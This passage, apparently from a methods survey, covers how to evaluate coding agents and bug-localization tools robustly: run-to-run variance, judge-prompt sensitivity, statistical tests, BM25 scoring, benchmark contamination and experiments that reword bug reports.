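In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a repair agent's results vary on identical text. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Results still varied at temperature 0, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token ranks highest.

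Small differences grow during a run. On one Django task at temperature 0, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its new method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. If the two runs had started from different descriptions, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference in outcome to the wording.

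To measure consistency, Bjarnason and colleagues use pass^*k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* attempts. With *m* runs per task and *c*ᵢ successes on task *i*, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Without any rewording, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average with one of the scaffolds, but only 49.1% in all five attempts. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on average and 15.5% in all five attempts. These are robust drops of 23% and 55%.

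A worst-case score therefore needs a control in which the agent gets the original text the same number of times. In this invented example, the agent attempts 100 issues:

| Condition | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Original text, one run | 60 |
| Original text, all of five runs | 47 |
| Five paraphrases, one run each, all solved | 41 |

The middle row shows that repeating the original text accounts for 13 of the 19 lost issues, which leaves about 6 for the wording. Nobody can identify six particular issues that the wording spoiled, because the 47 and the 41 would both change somewhat if the researcher repeated the experiment. The drop of 6 is also larger than the loss a user would notice. If paraphrasing lowers the chance of solving an issue once from 95% to 90%, the chance of solving it five times in a row falls from 77% to 59%.

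Flip rates need the same control. An agent that solves an issue with probability *p* gives different results in two identical runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is one half. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports two identical runs of each of three models on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The outcomes differed on 16% of the tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 20% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 12% for MiniMax-M2.5. A flip rate of 18% in a rewording experiment with one of these models would therefore be weak evidence on its own that wording matters.

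The number of runs an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues tabulate the runs per condition that give an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level. Their figures match the standard formula, in which σ is the standard deviation of the score between identical runs:

$$n \approx 2 \left( \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta} \right)^2$$

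With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs of each wording, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers assume 500 tasks. On 100 similar tasks, the variance would be five times as large, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 45 runs of each wording.

Conclusions about a single task are even harder to draw. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They did not vary the wording, but the same kind of noise affects a search for the worst description of one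 bug.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Vulnerability detectors and code reviewers can miss faulty code or flag sound code. The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty code that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*ₐ is the share of sound code that it flags. Paired datasets such as PrimeVul contain both faulty and sound code.

If a new wording lowers the hit rate, the tool may have become worse at recognizing faults, or it may just be flagging less of everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by modelling the tool as giving each piece of code a suspicion score and flagging whatever exceeds a threshold. In this model, the scores of sound code form a bell curve, and the scores of faulty code form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from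 the midpoint between the centres, so a positive *c* means the tool is biased against flagging code.

$$d' = z(H) - z(F_a) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F_a)\right]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.80) is 0.84, because 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0.84.

Rewording the issue description that accompanies the code might, for example, lower the hit rate from 80% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 30% to 13%.

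| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, and its *z* | 80%, 0.84 | 60%, 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate, and its *z* | 30%, −0.52 | 13%, −1.13 |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Threshold *c* | −0.16 | 0.44 |
| Correct verdicts, with equal numbers of faulty and sound items | 75% | 73.5% |

With the text added, the tool separates faulty from sound code as well as before but flags less of both, a shift that experiments on framing have also found. Judged by its hit rate alone, it would seem to have become much worse. If false alarms had stayed at 30%, *d′* would have fallen to 0.78, and the tool would have lost some of its ability to tell faulty from sound code. A higher threshold can still do harm, because a team that relies on the tool will ship more of the vulnerabilities it no longer flags. The remedy is different from that for a fall in *d′*, however, because lowering the threshold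 may be enough.

The calculation is correct only if the two curves have the same shape and width, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to check this. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite *z*, so researchers usually add half a case to the counts first.

### When a language model keeps the score

When another language model grades review comments, the score can depend on the wording of what this judge reads.

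In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the 174 pull requests that introduced them. Claude Opus 4.5 described each bug in under 100 words, using the issue text and the fix. A judge model reads this description, the names of the files changed in the fix and one review comment. It labels the comment a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The detection rate is the share of pull requests with at least one hit, and the usefulness rate is the share of comments that are not noise.

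To see how much the judge mattered, Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments under three prompts, which they call balanced, strict and lenient. GPT-5.2 wrote all the comments in this table in a single pass.

| Judge | Detection: balanced | Strict | Lenient | Usefulness: balanced | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 81.7% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
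| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 99.1% | 94.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3% | 21.8% | 26.4% | 77.8% | 41.1% | 15.4% |

When GPT-5.4 judges the same reviews, the usefulness rate ranges from 35% to 99% depending on the judge's prompt. Two of the three judges gave their lowest usefulness rates under the lenient prompt. This may be because that prompt contains instructions to be generous but no label definitions, whereas the balanced prompt defines all three labels and limits the noise label to comments that are really unhelpful. Detection rates vary less, by up to 7.5 points.

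Comparisons between detection rates are more robust than the rates themselves. When GPT-5.2 reread and revised its own review, a procedure called Reflexion, its detection rate rose with every judge and every prompt. The gain ranged from 2.9 to 8.7 points.

Three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments and often disagreed, with agreement between any two of them ranging from 48% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72% of these comments, and much of its error came from labelling hits as valid suggestions.

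In an experiment on rewording, the judge can make the reviewer's bug detection appear to depend on wording when it does not. Suppose the reference description of the `split_invoice` bug reads "integer division discards the remainder". The reviewer may write "the remainder is lost here" if the pull request mentions a remainder, and "a penny can go missing" if it mentions pennies. Both comments identify the bug, but a judge that relies on shared vocabulary might accept only the first. A researcher can test for this by rewording the reference description and having the judge score the same comments again.

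*CR-Bench-v2* can't provide *d′* and *c*, because every pull request in it contains a defect. It has no clean changes on which to count false alarms, and a comment about a different real bug counts as a valid suggestion.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues list nine common pitfalls in research on language models and security, including inaccurate labels from language models and sensitivity to prompts. They reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one pitfall in each. Prompt sensitivity affected more than a fifth of the papers.

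### Paired tests and many comparisons

A test that pairs the two wordings of each issue is usually more precise, because it cancels out differences in difficulty between issues. For passes and failures, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which ignores issues with the same result under both wordings and checks whether losses and gains are equally likely. The Copilot study had 14 losses and 24 gains, for which the exact test gives *p* = 0.14. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the result does not establish that the paraphrases helped overall.

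Pereira and colleagues use a permutation test to compare single-pass reviews with revised ones. For each pull request, they randomly swap the labels "single-pass" and "revised", then recalculate the difference in detection rates, repeating this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. To calculate confidence intervals, they resample whole pull requests, keeping each one's comments together. Studies of rewording similarly need to keep paraphrases of the same issue together, because five paraphrases each of 100 issues are not 500 independent observations.

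Many studies test several models, several kinds of rewording, or both. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict, sorts the *p*-values, compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and counts every result as significant up to the last one that falls below its limit. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5% or less.

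Pereira and colleagues compared single-pass and revised reviews for four models with three judges, which makes 12 comparisons. Eight have *p*-values below 0.05, but only four remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction and two after Bonferroni. This weakens any claim based on one particular model and judge. It doesn't justify dismissing the effect, because all 12 differences are in the same direction and the tests are far from independent, since the three judges scored the same comments.

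A non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference. According to Claude Sonnet 4.5, revision raised GPT-5.2's detection rate by 5.7 points from a base of 26.4% (*p* = 0.083). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 11.5 points, so the true gain could be zero or about twice the estimate. Small studies of rewording face the same problem. Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues under two wordings and solves 12 only with the original wording and 6 only with the new one. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.24. The estimated drop is 6 points, but the interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 14-point drop. To claim that a tool is robust, researchers should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

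### Odds ratios

Some experiments vary several things at once, such as the model, the issue and the parts of the report that remain. Researchers often analyse them with a mixed-effects logistic regression. In a simple version, *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the agent solves issue *i* in run *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the description was altered and 0 if it was not:

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i$$

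The term *u*ᵢ represents how easy issue *i* is compared with the others, which helps separate the effect of a hard issue from the effect of a bad description. The left side is the log odds of success, so changing the description multiplies the odds by exp(β₁), the odds ratio.

An odds ratio of 0.65 means that the agent's odds of solving an issue fall by 35%, which is a smaller drop than solving 35% fewer issues. If the agent solves a particular issue 60% of the time with the original text, its odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying by 0.65 gives odds of 0.975, which is a probability of 0.975/1.975, or about 49%. The chance of success falls by 11 percentage points, whereas a 35% reduction would have brought it down to 39%.

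The same conversion is wrong for a benchmark on which the agent solves 60% of the issues on average. The odds ratio applies within each issue, and it moves the probability most when the outcome is uncertain. In this invented set of 100 issues, every issue has an odds ratio of 0.65:

| Number of issues | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 60% | 49.4% |
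| 40 | 25% | 17.8% |
| Average | 60% | 54% |

The average falls by 6 points instead of 11, because the agent solves nearly all the easy issues and few of the hard ones with or without the alteration. An odds ratio calculated from the two averages would be 0.78, which looks like a weaker effect even though the effect on each issue's odds is the same. Two benchmarks can therefore show different average drops even if the alteration has the same effect on the odds for every issue in both. To get the average effect from a fitted model, a researcher has to calculate the probability of success for each issue with and without the alteration, then average the differences. Similarly, the odds ratios that studies have found for the contents of bug reports can't be converted into a number of lost fixes without the baseline success rates.

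## Evidence from unaltered reports

Real bug reports vary in how closely their language matches the code, so researchers can study a tool's dependence on wording without rewriting any reports. They sort existing reports by wording and compare how often the tool succeeds in each group. This avoids the risk of a faulty paraphrase, but the groups differ in their bugs as well as their wording.

### How BM25 ranks files

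The dependence is easiest to see in retrieval-based bug localization, where the report serves as a search query. Niu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Information Retrieval-based Bug Localization*, trace these tools from simple word matching in 2004, through versions that added project history and stack traces (the lists of function calls that a crashing program prints), to the neural networks that appeared in 2015. BM25 belongs to the word-matching tradition and remains a common baseline. It scores file *d* for report *q* by adding up a contribution from every word *t* in the report:

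$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)} \qquad \text{IDF}(t) = \ln\frac{N+1}{n(t)+0.5}$$

Here *f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the file *d*, |*d*| is the file's length and avg is the average file length. *N* is the total number of files, and *n*(*t*) is the number that contain the word. The weight IDF is higher for words that occur in fewer files. The constant *k*₁ limits how much repetitions of a word add to the score, and *b* sets the discount for long files. Common values are *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

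Suppose the billing program has 100 files. `invoices.py` contains `split_invoice`, while `reminders.py` sends emails to customers who haven't paid, and those emails say "bill" where the rest of the code says "invoice". Both files are of average length, so the expression in brackets equals 1. The search splits names at underscores, reduces words to their stems, and ignores Python keywords and very common English words. These are the stems that matter, on the assumption that neither file contains any of the reports' other words:

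| Stem | Files containing it | IDF | In `invoices.py` | In `reminders.py` | In the original report | In the plain-language report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| split | 5 | 2.91 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| share | 5 | 2.91 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| invoice | 40 | 0.91 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| first | 20 | 1.59 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| bill | 10 | 2.26 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| missing | 10 | 2.26 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each "split" in a report adds 4.0 to the score of `invoices.py` (2.91 × (2 × 2.2)/(2 + 1.2)). The original report contains the stem three times, including the two inside the function name.

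A third version keeps the function's name, which helps to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of losing the name: "On uneven amounts, split_invoice comes out a cent short. For example, split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333. The result should add up to 1,000, and the first share should carry the extra cent."

| Report | Score of `invoices.py` | Score of `reminders.py` |
|---|---|---|
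| Original | 24.5 | 5.0 |
| Reworded, function name kept | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| Plain language ("Splitting a bill three ways leaves a penny missing") | 4.0 | 7.3 |

The reworded report lowers the correct file's score by about a third, but the file still ranks first by a wide margin. With the plain-language report, `invoices.py` matches only on "splitting", and the reminder emails rank above it because they match "bill" and "missing". BM25 doesn't treat "bill" and "invoice" as related words.

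### Results by type of report

This mismatch between the reporter's vocabulary and the programmer's is known as the lexical gap. To measure its effect on real reports, Ciborowska, Decker and Damevski (2022), in *Online Adaptable Bug Localization for Rapidly Evolving Software*, randomly sampled 322 reports from 40 Java projects. One author sorted the reports into three types. A code-reference report names the code directly, often through a stack trace. A shared-terms report shares words with the faulty classes but doesn't point to a location. A natural-language report describes only the behaviour. One natural-language report, from the storage system BookKeeper, describes how an empty ledger can lose its backup copies after a crash, and mentions none of the five classes that the developers changed.

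The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for JINGO, a tool by Ciborowska and colleagues, and for an earlier model by Corley and colleagues.

| Type of report | Number | JINGO | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code references | 165 | 0.455 | 0.365 |
| Shared terms | 100 | 0.257 | 0.272 |
| Natural language only | 57 | 0.226 | 0.178 |

With both tools, MRR on natural-language reports is about half that on code-reference reports, even though neither tool requires exact matches. Both are topic models, which represent a text as a mixture of topics inferred from words that tend to occur together. JINGO also learns from past fixes which topics in reports go with which topics in code. That seems to help with natural-language reports, as JINGO scores only slightly lower on them than on the shared-terms reports.

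JINGO's large drop between the first two rows comes partly from its design, which gives extra weight to file names and relies more on the code's vocabulary when a report contains many code terms. The figures are also weak evidence about the best tools of the time. In a wider comparison, JINGO reached an MRR of 0.323, while BRTracer, a word-matching tool that also uses stack traces, reached 0.471. Only one person sorted the reports, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have put a report in a different group.

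### Rankers trained on issues and fixes

Newer rankers learn the connection between reports and code from examples. In *SWERANK*, Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on issues from 3,387 Python repositories, pairing each issue with the functions that developers changed to resolve it. The model turns the report and each function into a vector (a list of numbers) and ranks the functions by their cosine similarity to the report, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A larger language model then reorders the top candidates.

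Reddy and colleagues tested the system on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They counted a task as a success only if every function the developers had changed was among the first ten on the list.

| Method | Success within the first ten |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.9% |
| LocAgent, an agent that explores a map of the code, with Claude 3.5 | 77.4% |
| SweRank's larger embedding model | 82.1% |
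| The same, with the larger reordering model | 88.7% |

This gain over BM25 could come from using shared words better or from relying on them less. To find out which, Reddy and colleagues grouped the tasks by Rouge-1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap between the issue and the functions to be changed. Accuracy generally fell as overlap fell. In the group with the lowest overlap, from 0.0 to 0.1, the embedding model still reached 65.2%, compared with 60.9% for LocAgent.

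Reddy and colleagues conclude that their model doesn't rely solely on matching keywords, and the 65.2% result supports that. The comparison with LocAgent is less secure because the two percentages match 15 and 14 successes out of 23. Unless the group was considerably larger, the difference may be a single task.

They also grouped the tasks by the cosine similarity between issue and functions, as measured by a separate embedding model from Google. Accuracy was nearly perfect above 0.8 and fell as similarity fell. This is close to circular, because a ranker that sorts functions by similarity will do well when the right function is very similar to the report. It does show that training has made the ranker less dependent on exact words, though it still depends on how the report describes the bug. A ranker like this probably places "bill" and "invoice" close together, so it might well rank `invoices.py`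 first for the plain-language report. A symptom that resembles nothing in the faulty function, such as an accountant's complaint that the monthly books don't balance, would be harder, because the ranker doesn't run the program and can't trace the symptom to its cause. The reordering model, which reads the report and the candidate functions together, improved results most in the low-overlap and low-similarity groups.

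The training data may contribute to this limit. Reddy and colleagues kept a training pair only if an existing embedding model already ranked the changed function among the 20 most similar to the issue. They filtered the data because many issues are too vague to teach the model anything, and training without the filter made the model worse than it was before. But the filter also discards clear reports that describe the bug in unfamiliar terms, which would require the model to learn to rely less on wording.

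### Rewriting the query

Another remedy is to change the query but keep the search method. In *Reformulate, Retrieve, Localize*, Caumartin and Melo (2025) used the language model Qwen3-30B to extract a short explanation of the bug, file names and paths, function and variable names, code snippets, stack traces and error messages from each bug report. They then used different combinations of these fields as BM25 queries. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one correct file in first place or among the first ten. Long Code Arena contains 150 tasks in Python, Java and Kotlin.

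| Query | SWE-bench Lite: first | First ten | Long Code Arena: first | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, unchanged | 40.0% | 75.3% | 32.0% | 71.3% |
| Explanation only | 37.0% | 75.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% |
| Names and snippets only | 47.0% | 73.3% | 44.7% | 68.7% |
| Explanation, names and snippets | 47.6% | 85.3% | 44.0% | 81.3% |

The best combination raises first-place accuracy by 7.6 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 12 points on Long Code Arena. Since the search formula and the code stay the same, the whole gain comes from the query's text. The explanation is the closest thing in the table to a reworded report. Used alone, it ranks a correct file first slightly less often than the full report does. Most of the gain in first-place accuracy comes from keeping the names and code and discarding the rest of the report.

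The method therefore helps most with reports that already contain good clues among a lot of other text. The plain-language `split_invoice` report has no names or snippets to extract, so a tool would need to get the missing vocabulary from another source, such as the code itself. *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* presents IQLoc, a tool that does this. It retrieves an initial list of files with BM25, uses a trained model to judge which of their methods fit the report, and builds a new query from important words in both the report and those methods.

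A prominent name in a bug report can be misleading. For example, a report about the Java project Spring Webflow asks for a way to turn off snapshots and mentions problems with `PersistenceContext`, but the fault was in the code that compresses a different object, `FlowExecution`. A search with the full report ranked the first faulty file 53rd, and two earlier tools that selected `PersistenceContext` as a keyword ranked it 13th and 18th. IQLoc's trained model moved the file to 11th place, and the new query moved it to first. The example was chosen to show IQLoc at its best.

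### Reports that contain the solution

If an issue already contains the solution, a repair agent's success on it is not evidence that the agent analysed the code. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the issues behind the patches that SWE-agent, an early repair agent, had produced with GPT-4 on the full SWE-bench. Three of them independently compared each patch with the developers' fix. In 82 of 251 cases (33%), the issue or the comments below it spelled out the solution. One SymPy issue contained the exact lines of code needed. The proportion was almost the same on two subsets of the benchmark, with 18 of 54 solved tasks on SWE-bench Lite and 37 of 112 on SWE-bench Verified.

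Aleithan and colleagues report that the agent's resolution rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% once they exclude suspicious patches. Leaked solutions account for less than half of that fall, as the counts show:

| Patches remaining | Number | Share of the 2,294 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as resolved | 286 | 12.5% |
| Logs confirm that all tests passed | 251 | 10.9% |
| No solution in the issue or comments | 169 | 7.4% |
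| Also not wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated place | 91 | 4.0% |

Even the drop from 10.9% to 7.4% is an upper limit on what the leaks contributed, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks without them. Aleithan and colleagues also count solutions in the comments as leaks and state that the models receive them. The standard SWE-bench procedure gives a model the issue text but not the later discussion, so the agent may not have seen some of the 82 solutions.

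To tell whether leaks help, we also need to know how common they are among the tasks the agent failed. Bruno and colleagues found a fix described in words in 19% of their bug reports and a fix given as code in 9%. The 33% rate among solved tasks looks somewhat high by comparison, which is what we would expect if leaks make tasks easier. But the two teams used different definitions, and Bruno and colleagues did not count comments.

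Aleithan and colleagues then collected newer issues with no solution in the text or comments, of which the same agent resolved only 0.55%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the missing solutions, because the new issues also involved different bugs and were too recent for the model to have seen in training.

### Bugs the model has seen before

Most SWE-bench issues and their fixes have been public for years. A model trained on them may need only enough of the description to recognize the bug. OpenAI's audit found models that could reproduce fixes from memory, and two later studies try to measure how common this is.

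Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models the identifier of each task in SWE-bench Verified, but no code, tests or patch. They divided the problem statement into small units of information and revealed these a few at a time, from general to specific. After each round, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained details of the task that the prompt hadn't yet given. Each model showed clear evidence of prior exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%.

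The 18% is stronger evidence than the 65%, which also includes cases where the model named only an affected file or function. Someone who knows Django well can often guess the file from a vague description without having seen the bug.

Chen and colleagues' main experiment kept the bugs and disguised the repositories. They applied four changes:

1. A language model rewrites the problem statement, and a second model checks that the rewrite preserves what the task requires.
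2. Files, functions and classes get new names, used consistently everywhere the agent looks. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`.
3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within each file.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, including the bug.

For the last two changes, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and that the bug was still there. Together, the four changes lowered the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Renaming lowered it more than any other single change. The agents also took more steps, and they used over 80% of the extra steps to explore the repository.

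Misleading names would slow down a human developer too, so the drop might mean that the disguised tasks were harder. To check this, the researchers disguised the repositories of issues that had appeared after the models' release. The agents again needed more steps, but their resolution rate stayed about the same. The drop on the older tasks is therefore more likely due to familiarity, though the models may have been familiar with the project as a whole rather than the particular bug.

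The experiment's rewritten problem statements may omit identifiers that the model treats as inessential, which removes localization cues as well as changing the wording. The combined drop therefore can't be attributed to the code alone. The separate result for renaming is more informative because renaming doesn't change the report's prose.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, look for evidence that a fix was in the training data in the first place. Their method has two stages. It first tests whether the model has seen the repository, by giving it the beginning of a code snippet and checking whether it can produce the exact continuation. The snippets have to occur repeatedly in that repository, be rare elsewhere and be hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability *P*₀ each time, the chance of at least *k* successes in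 *n* attempts is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With *P*₀ = 0.1, for example, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by luck about 1% of the time. The second stage checks whether the developers' fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff, by comparing the code or running the tests. If both stages are positive, Wu and colleagues treat the task as contaminated. On three open models whose training data is public, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean tasks.

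They then recalculated the published results of the ten leading systems without the contaminated tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty, which for SWE-bench Verified means one to four hours of work, resolution rates fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop was much smaller for recent systems, about 5% in 2025 compared with 40% in 2023. This may mean that newer models depend less on memory, as Wu and colleagues suggest. That explanation fits less well with the drops that Chen and colleagues found in 2026, but the two studies compare different things. Removing contaminated tasks leaves a different set of bugs, which may be easier or harder for other reasons, whereas disguising a repository keeps the bug the same.

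A memorized fix can make a model look either robust or sensitive to rewording. If the model recognizes the bug only by a distinctive phrase, a paraphrase may cause a failure that wouldn't occur on a new bug.

### Easy bugs and informative reports

Reports that share many words with the code may also describe easier bugs. A crash usually produces a stack trace, which names functions and often shows where the fault is, while a total that is a cent short produces no trace because the program runs to the end. Someone who knows the code well enough to name the faulty function may also have partly diagnosed the bug before reporting it. In each case, the tool would do better on the report with more matching words even if the words themselves made no difference.

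Such differences can be large. In the SweRank results, LocAgent's accuracy on SWE-bench Lite was 82.0% on the simplest issues but 47.1% on those that required changes to two or three functions. If the low-overlap reports more often concern bugs of that kind, part of the fall in accuracy comes from the bugs rather than from the low overlap. In an invented example with 200 reports, a tool ignores function names completely and succeeds on 80% of one-function bugs and 40% of the others.

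| | One-function bugs | Other bugs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report names the function | 80 | 20 | 72% |
| Report doesn't name it | 20 | 80 | 48% |

Naming the function appears to be worth 24 points, although it has no effect at all.

In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 55,000 issues from five bug localization benchmarks. They found that 29% to 44% of the issues in each benchmark were requests for features, code clean-ups and similar tasks rather than bug reports. On a sample of 382 issues that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier was about 93% accurate.

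When they removed these issues from the test data of one large benchmark, all six localization tools they tried did worse. MRR fell by 5% to 8% for five of the tools, and by 22% for the simplest, which only compares weighted word counts. That tool's MRR was already very low, and fell from 0.069 to 0.054. About a third of the issues weren't bugs, yet they made up 53% of the cases in which the tool ranked a correct file first. One issue in another project lists the files where programmers have misspelled "Transaction" as "Trasaction". Matching words is enough to find those files, and there is no faulty behaviour to trace. Including such issues makes word matching look better at finding bugs than it is.

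Statistical models that relate repair success to the contents of a report can adjust for recorded differences, such as the number of functions changed, but not for how much of the problem the reporter had already worked out, because no dataset records it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the tool the same bug twice and changing only the wording of the report.

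## Experiments that reword the report and keep the bug

If an agent attempts the same bug with two different descriptions, the bug's difficulty can't explain a difference in the results. But the descriptions may differ in several ways, in which case the experiment shows that the text matters but not which difference is responsible.

### Shorter and more casual at the same time

*Saving SWE-Bench* (2026), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, used patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite existing repository tasks as the kind of requests users write. Kim and colleagues object that these transformations change several properties of a description at once. Rewritten this way, the invented report might become "fix split_invoice, a cent goes missing". This version is more casual than the original, but it also lacks the example call and the rule about the first share. An agent that solves the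 original and fails this version may have failed because of the tone or because it wasn't told who should get the extra cent.

Telling these apart takes a third version, casual but complete. If *Y* is the resolution rate, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{formal, full}} - Y_{\text{casual, short}} = (Y_{\text{formal, full}} - Y_{\text{casual, full}}) + (Y_{\text{casual, full}} - Y_{\text{casual, short}})$$

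A study that tests only the first and last versions measures the left side. Suppose the resolution rate falls from 60% to 48%. The style could account for the whole 12-point drop, or the missing facts could, or the casual style could have raised the rate by 3 points while the missing facts lowered it by 15. If style is the cause, developers need to train the tool on casual requests, but if facts are missing, the tool should ask the user for them.

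### Seven models on realistic requests

RealSWE includes the complete casual version, but Kim and colleagues first tested the combined effect of casual wording and missing information. For each of their 381 tasks, they picked one short, casual request, in proportions that match the recorded sessions in SWE-chat. Nearly three quarters of the requests contain only the problem or the requested feature, and the rest add miscellaneous details such as a link or a date. The requests average 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted each task three times with the original description and three times with the casual request, using mini-swe-agent with a limit of 100 steps.

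| Model | Original | Realistic | Change, all tasks | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
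| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. Each lost 10% to 16% of its original score. Scores fell more on bug fixes than on feature requests. Six of the models also cost more per task, by 6.2% on average, and took slightly more steps. The extra steps seem to have gone to exploration that didn't make up for the information missing from the requests.

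The only change in the ranking was that MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen shifted by 3.7 points in MiMo's favour (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3, *p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence for a real change of rank. Their test counts a task as solved if the model solved it in at least two of the three runs. In the average rates shown above, the shift is only 1.5 points, from 1.0 behind to 0.5 ahead. Seven models also form 21 pairs, and a *p*-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence when the pair was selected from that many. It is safer to conclude that the two models perform about equally in both conditions, although MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per realistic task and Qwen costs 16.1.

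### Changing the style alone

Four of the models, two from DeepSeek and two from the MiMo family, also attempted the versions in between. The first of these keeps every field and changes only the style. The others drop one more field each time. These are the resolution rates for the 192 bug fixes:

| Version | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 | Average change from the row above |
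|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4% | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.5% | |
| Casual style, all fields | 57.8% | 56.4% | 55.7% | 55.0% | 0.0 |
| Additional information removed | 55.9% | 57.1% | 53.3% | 51.6% | −1.8 |
| Environment also removed | 56.6% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 54.9% | +0.7 |
| Reproduction steps also removed | 56.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 52.8% | −0.7 |
| Desired behaviour also removed | 48.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 45.7% | −8.0 |

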